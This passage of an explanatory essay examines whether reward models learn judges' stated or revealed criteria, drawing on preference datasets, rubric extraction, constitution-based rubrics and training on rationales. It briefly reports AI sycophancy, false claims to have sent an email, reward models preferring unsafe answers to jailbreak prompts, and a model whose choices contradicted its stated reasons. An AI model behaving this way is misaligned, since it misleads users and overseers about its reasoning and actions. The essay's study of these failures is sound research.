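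The table gives some of the results. The last column is the average change, in percentage points, in a response's chance of winning when it has the feature and the other response doesn't.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
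| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Judges might well disown some of these weights. Movva and colleagues found that in the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests. Voters overwhelmingly chose the other response, which often contained unsafe material. Weights also differed between groups. Flippant jokes helped a response on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so a reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets would learn from conflicting choices.

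Movva and colleagues tested how much of what a reward model learns such features capture. They compared predictions using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The interpretable features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same choices averaged 0.766. On average across the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, with 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF.

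This is impressive for about four active features per pair. But the regression predicts people's choices, not the reward model's scores, so the 67% doesn't show that the reward model relies on these features. Embeddings are also unlikely to reveal whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. They suggest that correctness may account for part of the remaining gap. The revealed weights from this method could therefore make judges seem to care more about style, and less about accuracy, than they do.

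A second experiment in the same paper tested more directly what reward models learn. Movva and colleagues trained one reward model on the original LMArena votes and others on votes with up to 1,000 labels reversed. They reversed the labels on the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They then tested the models on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models on which guessing would score 25%. The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%. Reversing 1,000 labels raised the score to 46.2%, with little effect on other abilities.

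A score far below chance means that the first model had learned to prefer unsafe responses, as the voters did, rather than failing to learn about safety at all. Changing the voters' apparent preference changed the model's. The experiment tests only one powerful cue and doesn't establish that the model gave it the same weight as the voters did. Still, it is the clearest evidence here that a reward model learns the preferences in voters' choices, whether or not anyone would endorse them.

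#### Judges' own explanations

Some judges in the Community Alignment dataset wrote rationales for their choices. Movva and colleagues had a model judge check 5,000 of these rationales for any of the four active features for the pair. It found a match in 60.4% of them, compared with 33.3% when it checked for four randomly chosen inactive features. In one match, the human judge wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to follow, and the feature was the use of lists.

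This result shows that people often mention real differences between the responses, but not that their stated and revealed weights agree. A feature is active because the two responses differ on it, whether or not it affected the choice, so someone could always mention a real difference and still be wrong about which one decided their choice. The model judge was also instructed to ignore direction, so it could match a human judge's praise to a feature that normally counts against a response.

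#### Correlation and cause

Movva and colleagues warn that they can't be sure the features cause people's choices, and that models can learn features that don't. For example, the 34-point penalty for sustainability probably reflects judges rejecting advice that nobody had asked for. In one case, a user asked for ideas for formal outfits, and the losing response recommended renting clothes to protect the environment. A dislike of environmentalism seems less likely, since 75% of the judges described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

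A reward model that penalised every mention of sustainability would predict these choices well. But it would also give a low score to a good answer to a question about sustainability. So even if reward models recover revealed weights, those weights may be a by-product of the pairs developers collected rather than something that influenced the judges.

### Rubrics extracted from reward models

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with reward models rather than with people's choices, as Movva and colleagues did. Its method, which OpenAI published as ARGO, searches for a written rubric that reproduces a reward model's preferences.

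One language model writes many candidate rubrics. A model judge then uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses. A rubric scores higher the more closely the judge's probabilities match the reward model's, and reinforcement learning trains the rubric-writing model to produce higher-scoring rubrics. Between rounds, the method rewrites that model's prompt to include what worked and what didn't. The result is a plain-language description of the reward model.

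Sodhi and colleagues did this for reward models trained on data from two groups of people. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, while Population B consisted of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The rubric for Population A put relevance and concrete outputs, such as code, lists and plans, ahead of accuracy, and described such outputs as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also included a preference for accepting the user's premise and confirming the user's view in a confident tone, which Sodhi and colleagues call mild sycophancy.

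The rubric for Population B emphasised accuracy and following instructions exactly more heavily. It penalised invented details, unrequested menus of options, and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email.

One would expect these differences if reward models learn the preferences of whoever makes the choices. But the two groups also saw different prompts and responses, and Sodhi and colleagues say the rubrics reflect differences in both the preferences and the material. Having both groups judge the same pairs would separate the two.

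The rubrics also identify criteria better than they measure weights. Midway through training, a rubric for Population B gave explicit percentages, including 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for tone. Later rubrics mostly dropped the numbers and left the model judge to balance the criteria, and they agreed more closely with the reward model. Some of that agreement may therefore come from the model judge's own weighting of the criteria.

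#### Labels from the model or from people

For Population A, rubrics trained to match the reward model's labels were about 76% accurate on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think this is probably because the reward model smooths over noise in people's choices, which makes the pattern easier to learn.

The meaning of the 12-point gap depends on which labels the rubrics had to predict, which Sodhi and colleagues don't specify. If both sets had to predict people's choices, the gap would be good evidence that the reward model had filtered out noise and kept the judges' policy. If both had to predict the reward model's labels, an advantage for the set trained on those labels would be unsurprising. The main results in the post do measure accuracy as agreement with the reward model.

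It is also possible that each set was scored against its own kind of label, in which case noise alone could produce a gap. Suppose people pick the response they usually prefer only 80% of the time. A rubric that perfectly described their usual preferences could match every label from a noise-free model but only 80% of the people's actual choices.

Even on the most favourable reading, the comparison would not show that the reward model gives the criteria the same weights as the judges do. The model's labels would be more consistent than the judges', and easier for a rubric to match, even if training had shifted some weight from accuracy to tone.

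### Agreement on choices and agreement on weights

Critics can make the same complaint about bootstrapping. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) argued that random linear models outperform real judges if each weight has the right sign. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) developed the point for models with unoptimised weights, including equal weights. If random weights can outperform a judge, outperforming the judge is no evidence that a model has found the judge's weights.

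Predicting the judge's choices is a better test, but wrong weights can do well on it too. The invented judge's revealed weights were 30 for accuracy, 20 for clarity and 50 for length. Suppose the three cues are unrelated, vary equally and follow a normal distribution. A model with equal weights would then favour the same response as the revealed weights in about 89% of pairs, even though it gives length a third of the weight instead of half. The stated weights of 60, 30 and 10 would agree with the revealed ones in about 74% of pairs. Testing a model's predictions could therefore probably rule out the stated weights, but it might not distinguish the revealed weights from a rough approximation.

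Those who think reward models recover revealed weights can reasonably reply that training doesn't stop when a model gets most of the pairs right. In 100,000 pairs, the equal-weights model would favour the wrong response in about 11,000, usually because length and the other cues favour different responses. Those pairs raise the loss, and the model can lower it by giving length more weight. Noise in the judges' choices slows this correction but doesn't change its direction.

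This answer assumes that the data include enough pairs in which the cues conflict, because if cues always go together, the choices may not determine their weights. It also assumes that training finds the best fit, although developers usually make only one pass over the data and start from a base model that already has biases. The reversed LMArena labels suggest that 1,000 pairs can be enough to overcome these obstacles for a strong cue. To test this for weaker cues, researchers would need to fit the same regression to people's choices and a reward model's choices on the same pairs, as some recent experiments do.

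## The case for recovering stated criteria

People who want reward models to follow judges' stated criteria propose supplementing judges' ordinary choices. Developers can tell judges which criteria to apply, build the criteria into the scoring, or train the model on judges' reasons as well as their choices. These methods all take extra work, so developers need a good reason to prefer the stated criteria when judges' choices point to different ones.

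### Why follow what people say?

The usual reason for recovering stated criteria is that people endorse them, and may not endorse the weights a regression finds in their choices. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a philosophical version of this argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They point out that a preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason, and they argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as helpfulness and honesty. A model that doesn't capture those reasons is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new cases in ways that person would endorse. For example, if a judge picks a long answer because it is the only correct one, the model should not score other long answers highly for their length.

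Tan and colleagues also note that developers usually ask judges a fairly narrow question, such as how well each response follows the instructions. Some influences on the judges' choices therefore look like mistakes. A teacher who is supposed to mark essays on their arguments but gives higher marks for neat handwriting has marked badly, even if handwriting has a large and stable weight in a regression. Stated criteria also make it easier to hold developers accountable, because users can read them, object to them and check whether the AI system follows them.

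The argument doesn't quite support the invented judge's weights of 60, 30 and 10. Tan and colleagues think that people sometimes cannot say how much of one value is worth how much of another, in which case exact weights would be partly made up. They accept a single score for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade, for example, correctness against verbosity. They want general-purpose assistants to follow standards that suit the assistant's role and that everyone with a stake in it has negotiated. Those standards would be stated criteria, but they would belong to a group and might differ from those any one judge would state.

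### Quick choices and considered ones

Some experimental evidence also suggests that algorithms can learn things from people's choices that those people would not want them to learn. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. The hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. For the others, the difference was 1.4 points and only marginally significant.

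Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. When both ranked films for the same users, the first put own-group recommendations an average of 2.7 places above the rest, and the second about one place. An algorithm can magnify a small bias for the same reason that a model of a judge can outperform the judge. The algorithm averages away the many other things that affect a person's choice of film, so the name has more influence on the ranking.

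A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. Neither the hurried nor the unhurried choices showed a significant own-group preference, and the estimate was slightly lower for the hurried ones (0.5 points against 0.8). The algorithm trained on the hurried choices still favoured own-group films more, by 3.3 places against 1.9 for the one trained on the unhurried choices. The evidence that hurry makes the choices themselves more biased therefore comes only from the first experiment.

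Agan and colleagues found a similar pattern on Facebook. They had 662 US users share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see posts in their News Feed, which learns largely from quick reactions. News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even when users wanted to see them just as much. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, showed no detectable bias. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, and people may give ratings they think will please a researcher. But when the team asked 50 participants what the study was about, none mentioned race.

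All of this concerns recommendation algorithms, though people who vote between chatbots in their spare time probably choose quickly too. It also supports learning from reflective judgments, which is a weaker conclusion than that reward models should recover stated criteria. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the general difficulty with an algorithm that predicts a radiologist's in-the-moment diagnoses when its developers hope to learn the radiologist's reflective judgments. But a reward model trained on careful choices would learn the weights those choices reveal, which may differ from the weights the judges would state.

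### Instructing and screening judges

The simplest approach is to keep the ordinary reward model and try to bring judges' choices closer to the stated criteria. Developers tell judges what should count and then discard judgments that look careless. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. It then trained and tested its reward model only on the 291 pairs where the judge had called one response "much better". When ten of the judges repeated their comparisons, they kept 73.9% of these strong preferences but only 58.6% of the slight ones.

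Such filters remove noise, but an attentive judge who always prefers the longer answer would pass all of them. To enforce a criterion, developers have to check judgments against it, perhaps by including some pairs in which the longer answer contains a planted error. Dropping slight preferences also discards useful comparisons, because close calls often require a judge to weigh one criterion against another.

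### Scoring with a weighted rubric

With a rubric, a model judge rates a response on each criterion, and the score is a weighted sum of the ratings. A developer could enter the stated weights of 60, 30 and 10 directly, and the hypothetical judge's preference for long answers would not affect them.

Many rubrics get their weights from something other than people's stated priorities. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has 12 features, such as the relevance of the memories used, and learns their weights from people's choices by logistic regression. It predicted 72.8% of choices by new judges, compared with 59.6% for a model judge that simply picked the better response. Although these weights are part of a rubric, they are revealed rather than stated. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores responses on ten safety rules and gives less weight to rules whose ratings have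 high entropy, meaning they are spread evenly over the scale. Those rules were worse at identifying the response people preferred, with a correlation of −0.96 between entropy and accuracy in one dataset. This is a sensible way to handle unreliable ratings, but the weights don't reflect anyone's opinion about the relative importance of privacy and discrimination.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a much larger rubric from Anthropic's published constitution, a long statement of how its Claude models should behave. A Claude model helped turn the constitution into 329 items, and the experiments used 89 of them. Each item describes a single behaviour, so overly harsh and overly soft feedback are separate items. To rate sycophancy, the grader also looks at responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed and checks whether the substance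 changes.

Gaebler and colleagues took the criteria from the constitution but inferred the weights from AI judgments. They had three models rank responses with the constitution as a guide, and fitted a set of weights to each model's rankings. They then trained the same models with the resulting rewards. These are therefore also revealed weights, but they reveal the policy of a model judge rather than a person. Gemma 3 12B had a positive weight for sycophancy, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

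The gap between Gemma's instructions and its rankings resembles the one psychologists found in experts, but here the researchers could see it and correct it. After they penalised sycophancy in the reward and retrained the models, the models' ratings of a poem or a mathematical solution depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. Gaebler and colleagues also tried requiring weights to be at least zero for desirable behaviours and at most zero for undesirable ones. The constitution then determines the sign of each weight, and the rankings determine its size. This seems a good compromise, since most people are surer that accuracy is good than that it deserves 60 points out of 100, and Dawes's work suggests that getting the signs right achieves a lot.

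A rubric can also exclude an unwanted influence by having no item for it. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. AI systems trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias and carried it over to film recommendations, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric penalises treating men and women differently, but it has no item for whether the differences follow stereotypes, so adjusting its weights could hardly reproduce the bias. The same restriction would exclude anything valuable that the rubric's writers forgot. These experiments used fairly gentle training, with models learning from the best of a fixed set of responses. Reinforcement learning might expose gaps in the rubric that this method did not.

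### Training on reasons as well as choices

If judges explain their choices, a reward model can learn their criteria from the explanations without anyone writing a complete rubric. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first measured how often model judges give the same reasons as people. They sampled 250 comparisons from each of four areas of HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences. They used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points and remove vague or repeated ones, and they kept comparisons with three to seven points.

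Each model judge had to list a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance before it chose a response. Another model then compared this list with the expert's points and scored each match from 0 to 1. It could use each reason only once, so a single broad reason couldn't count as several specific ones. The measure, called rationale consistency, is

rationale consistency = average of (total match score / number of points the expert made)

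In one comparison, the prompt asked for adverts for something called Tips, with a "count limit 100". The expert preferred response B because response A used hashtags, went over 100 characters and never named the product, but noted that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B, and its reasons matched three of the expert's four points. The smaller o3-mini chose B too, but its reasons were B's emoji and the heading that described the adverts as under 100 characters, which matched none of the expert's points.

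Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and even the best had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, though both predicted the experts' choices about equally well. Using two very different models to do the matching gave nearly identical scores. The ranking of the models was also similar on a set of creative-writing comparisons with different judges.

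A score of 0.4 may be better than it sounds. Two experts who prefer the same response can have different reasons, and it is hard to say what a good score would be unless we know how often that happens. A model limited to five reasons also can't score above 0.71 against an expert who gave seven. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is more informative because both models faced the same limits.

Wang and colleagues then trained generative reward models on the experts' reasons. The reward was the product of two numbers. The first was 1 if the model chose the same response as the expert and 0 if it didn't. The second was average precision, which is higher when the reasons that match the expert's come early in the model's list. Suppose the expert made three points and the model matches two of them. If the matches are the model's first and third reasons, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 3 =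 0.56. If they are its fourth and fifth, average precision is (1/4 + 2/5) / 3 = 0.22. The table compares these models' rationale consistency with that of a model trained only on choices.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Choices only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Choices and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The model trained on choices alone and the one trained on choices and reasons did about equally well at choosing the right response during training, but they explained their choices very differently. After training on choices alone, 62% of the model's reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other, up from 18% before training. Hardly any did so after training on both. Training with reasons also raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 80.3% to 84.6% for the larger of the two models tested.

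On creative writing, which the training data didn't cover, rationale consistency rose only 1.4 points from its starting level, and the main benefit was preventing the decline that came with training on choices alone. Average precision also doesn't account for which of the expert's points mattered most. Training on it teaches a model to mention the criteria that experts mention, but not to weight them as experts do, so even perfect training of this kind might not recover the stated weights.

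*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) explains why choices teach a model little about reasons. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so a correct answer usually means the reasoning was sound. But a comparison has only two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time. In one of the paper's examples, a person preferred an account of the French Revolution because the other one contained historical errors. A model chose the same account, but its stated reason was better structure, and it labeled both accounts factually correct.

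Mismatches like this were common in their tests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the correct choice, its critique was flawed 26.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a small reward model. A critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from the main points of the human critique, so some of these critiques may have been reasonable. In a small check on 49 examples, however, this test agreed with the researchers' own labels about 92% of the time.

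Rewarding the model for matching human critiques improved its accuracy on all seven test sets, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. An AI system trained with this reward model wrote shorter responses than a system whose reward model was trained only on choices, and four model judges preferred its responses on average. The shorter responses are a promising sign that learning from reasons can weaken the preference for length that many judges would disown.

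### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A written reason is a stated criterion, and it may not be what caused the choice. Someone who prefers an answer because it is longer may write that it is more thorough, and sincerely believe it. Psychologists disagree about how often people misreport their reasons. A model trained on these data could learn to pick the longer answer and call it thorough, and it would receive the full reward because the training doesn't require the reason to produce the choice. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for its reasons, it learned to make choices that contradicted those reasons.

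Tan and colleagues respond to part of this objection. Even if people's reasons don't cause their choices, they can still justify them, and an AI system that is supposed to act on justified grounds could learn from those justifications. On this view, it doesn't matter that length swayed the judge, as long as thoroughness does make an answer better.

This answer works best for reasons that someone can check. Anyone can count whether an advert exceeds 100 characters, but a judge who calls an advert "more engaging" may just be responding to its emoji. Filtering out vague reasons therefore helps. There is also some evidence that training on reasons changes a model's choices as well as its explanations. It raised the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' smaller model from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests for biases towards style, among other things.

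But if the aim is justification, both training methods give too much weight to the judge's choices. Both methods credit good reasons only when the model also makes the same choice as the judge. If the judge chose a long, inaccurate answer, a model that correctly pointed out the error and chose the other response would get no credit. Anyone who thinks stated criteria should take precedence in such cases would do better to discard pairs in which the judge's reasons don't support the choice, or ask the judge to review them.

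### Do model judges weigh criteria as told?

Rubrics don't rely on judges' explanations of each choice, but they usually need a model judge to apply them. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) propose measuring schematic adherence, or how much of a model judge's overall verdict its rubric explains. This is similar to R² in policy capturing, with the rubric's criteria as the cues. The measure shows unexplained variation when a model judge departs from its rubric. A review, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), reports notable limits in how well language models follow instructions for evaluating text. High adherence would not show that a model judge applied its rubric correctly, since the criteria could fully explain its verdicts even if it gave them the wrong weights.

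Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 language models for a similar gap between recognising a cue and using it. In each scenario, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which account it supported. They then swapped the records and measured how far each model's choices moved towards the source that now had the better one. The table shows some of the results.

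| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All four models almost always identified the more reliable source, but the effect on their choices ranged from none to complete. Harries's doctors likewise looked at cues that had little effect on their prescriptions. A model judge might also correctly report an error in a response and still prefer that response.

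Explicit instructions can narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt with three Qwen models. In the two 27-billion-parameter models, restating the relevant facts increased the effect of the swap by 24.6 and 9 points. Organising the facts by source made little further difference, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect by another 39.2 and 47.2 points, to about 65 in both models. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the effect stayed below one point throughout. The experiment shows that some models respond strongly to a weighting rule, but it doesn't establish that they can follow one precisely, because the rule didn't specify how large the effect should be. The cues also concerned source reliability rather than response quality.

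Instructions can also affect how strict a judge is, as well as the weights. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared prompts for ten model judges that marked answers as right or wrong. Detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but the choice of prompt rarely affected accuracy.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found model judges more self-consistent than human experts in a matched comparison, and far more so than crowd workers. But consistent judges can still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that two widely deployed model judges almost always repeated their verdicts but were strongly biased by the order of the responses. The same study found very little bias towards long answers when model judges compared pairs under a single rubric, an encouraging sign that rubrics might remove the influence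 of length.

The best answer to the problem of adherence is to have the model judge rate each criterion separately, as in the work of Gaebler and colleagues, and then apply the weights exactly with a formula. This loses some flexibility, which may have helped the later rubrics that Sodhi and colleagues extracted from reward models. The ratings would also still contain errors, and if the judge's overall preference for a response raised its ratings on every criterion, the weights would have little effect.

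A criterion may not have the influence its weight suggests, even if the scores are combined exactly. Suppose a developer enters 60 for accuracy, 30 for clarity and 10 for length, but most responses are correct, so the ratings for clarity vary four times as much as those for accuracy or length. If the ratings are unrelated, the criteria's relative influence is 60 × 1, 30 × 4 and 10 × 1, or about 32%, 63% and 5%. A policy-capturing study of this reward model would find that clarity mattered twice as much as accuracy.

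The developer could restore the original proportions by dividing each rating by its standard deviation, but the judge may not have wanted that. "Accuracy counts for 60" could mean that accuracy should have the most influence on a typical comparison, or that a serious error should outweigh a large advantage in clarity, however rare such errors are. The developer would have to ask the judge which meaning they intended before building the rubric.

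## The case that reward models recover neither

The arguments so far assume that a judge has stated or revealed weights and that the reward model learns one set or the other. A sceptic can object that the learned weights may be a mixture that belongs to no single judge, that the judges may have no fixed weights to learn, or that the model may add weights of its own, for instance from its base model.

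Any one of these could be true without the others. Judges with firm but different priorities would still produce a mixture. One judge whose priorities shifted from day to day would leave nothing fixed to learn. A model could distort the weights of even a single, consistent judge.

### Mixing judges who disagree

Suppose every judge gives accuracy a weight of 1, but half give length a weight of +2 and the other half −2. In each pair, one response is one unit more accurate than the other and is equally likely to be one unit longer or one unit shorter.

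When the more accurate response is also longer, judges who like length pick it with probability σ(1 + 2), or 95%, and judges who dislike length pick it with probability σ(1 − 2), or 27%. The average is 61%. When the more accurate response is shorter, the two probabilities swap and the average is still 61%. A reward model trained without judge identities will therefore learn a weight of 0 for length, although length is the most important cue for every judge. It will also learn a weight of only 0.45 for accuracy, because it fits the disagreement about length as random error.

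The table shows what happens with other mixtures of the same judges.

| Judges who like length | Pooled weight for accuracy | Pooled weight for length | Judges' average weight for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 1.35 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Unless the judges all agree, the pooled weights match neither group's weights, and they usually don't match the average either. *PEBS* (2026) likewise criticizes reward models that pool people's scores for fitting an average rater who corresponds to no individual.

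Someone who thinks reward models recover revealed weights could correctly reply that a regression on the pooled choices would give exactly the same numbers, so the model has recovered the group's revealed weights. But those weights can be a poor description of how anyone in the group judges. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) illustrates this with two people who like their coffee at different temperatures. Their pooled choices are close to 50-50 over large ranges of temperature, as if both hardly cared how hot their coffee was.

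### Reward modeling as an election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed the general effect of pooling. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't part of the model's input, such as the judge's identity or instructions. They proved that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the other responses to the same prompt.

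The proof is short in the version that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give. Assume unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score it likes. The loss is then lowest when, for every response y,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

where z is a randomly drawn response to the same prompt. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

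*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five voters. Two rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue above red and red above green. Red wins seven individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so red gets the highest score even though three of the five voters like blue best. The paper finds this counterintuitive, though it isn't obviously wrong, since nobody ranks red last and two voters rank blue last. But without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are in the data. Halpern and colleagues describe a related result, that adding near-copies of one response, which language models produce in large numbers, can change the scores of the others.

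Borda counts also don't measure how strongly a judge prefers one answer to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The students who need a grant care far more, but each of their choices counts the same as anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to mention grants less.

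Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the pooled ranking matches average utility if judges' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Pooling fails for the grants because opinions about them vary much more than opinions about other content. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) puts an upper limit on the harm, which depends on how strongly choices follow utilities. If a judge picks the best possible response over the worst only 73% of the time, the ideal response has at most 1.17 times the average utility of the Borda winner. For judges who almost never get that comparison wrong, the limit can be 25 times or more.

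Siththaranjan and colleagues tested hidden context on the HH-RLHF data, where some judges were told to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each half of the data and one on both, then showed the models pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. The combined model also picked the more helpful response less often than the helpfulness model, 68.2% of the time against 72.6%, so its priorities matched neither set of instructions. The developers could have labeled each pair with the instructions its judge received, but nobody records most of the differences between judges.

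#### Rankings that nobody holds

Real reward models compute scores from shared features, so they can't score each response independently. Halpern and colleagues explain that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the pooled model can score one response higher even though every judge prefers the other, so its ranking matches no judge's. This happens because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and the fit may get a unanimous pair wrong to do better on many others. These are constructed cases, and nobody knows how common they are in practice.

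Disagreement among judges can also leave no shared ranking to learn. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Three equal groups of judges with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce this pattern. To predict it, a reward model would have to score A about 0.69 points above B, B the same amount above C, and C the same amount above A, which is impossible because the three differences must add up to zero. The best the model can do is give all three responses the same score, which predicts a 50% chance for every pair even though every judge has a firm ranking.

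### Separate models for different judges

The obvious remedy is to stop pooling data from different judges. *TIGER* (2026) trains five separate reward models for taste in research ideas, each on the ratings and rankings from a single source. At least one of those sources, Haiku, is a language model, but developers could train models for individual people in the same way. They would need a lot of data from each person, so other methods share some data across judges. *MiCRo* (2025) fits several Bradley-Terry models, one for each hidden group of judges. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of scoring functions that all judges share, and separate weights on them for each judge. This is close to policy capturing, except that the method also learns the cues.

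Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per judge cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one that is evenly and strongly divided, but that two per judge can be enough under fairly mild conditions. In the half-and-half example, suppose each judge sees two pairs of responses that differ only in length, by one unit. Indifferent judges would choose the longer response both times or the shorter one both times in 50% of cases, while judges with weights of +2 or −2 would do so in 79%. Developers can see this difference only if they record which judge made each choice.

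Some evidence suggests that individual models predict better than shared ones. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Small neural networks trained on one person's choices predicted that person's other choices better than a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's. But the models differed in type as well as training data, which may explain some of the advantage. For chatbots, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that reward models shared across all users reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses. This suggests that individual models are needed, but doesn't show that they would work.

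All these methods assume that each judge's preferences are stable enough to model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should check this assumption before they personalise anything.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), thinks people often form a preference only when asked for it. The paper opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, the last of whom says of his calls that "they ain't nothing till I call them". When options are complex or unfamiliar, people put together an answer on the spot instead of recalling one, and how the question is asked affects the answer.

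The standard evidence is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated in a series of experiments, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. A typical pair of bets there was:

- an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24;
- a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose each about equally often. But when they had to name their lowest selling price for each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the riskier one. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did so.

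The explanation is that choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, while prices depended mostly on the amounts of money. Slovic suggests that a cue gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer, so people naming a price start from the payoff and adjust it too little for the odds. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

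The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result in 1979 and listed 13 possible objections to it, but they still found the reversals. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who compare chatbot responses work under none of these conditions.

Choosing between options leads people to give more weight to the most important criterion, perhaps because it makes a good reason for choosing. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied that only 4% would have picked it. If that carries over to AI responses, judges would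 give their top criterion more weight in preference pairs than when rating responses one at a time.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) looked for such differences between ways of judging AI responses. Judges scored responses from 1 to 7, seeing them either one or two at a time. The two methods disagreed about which response was better in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper suggests that judges attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. Some of the disagreement must be ordinary inconsistency, and some may come from ties, so 58% overestimates true reversals.

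### Judges who change their answers

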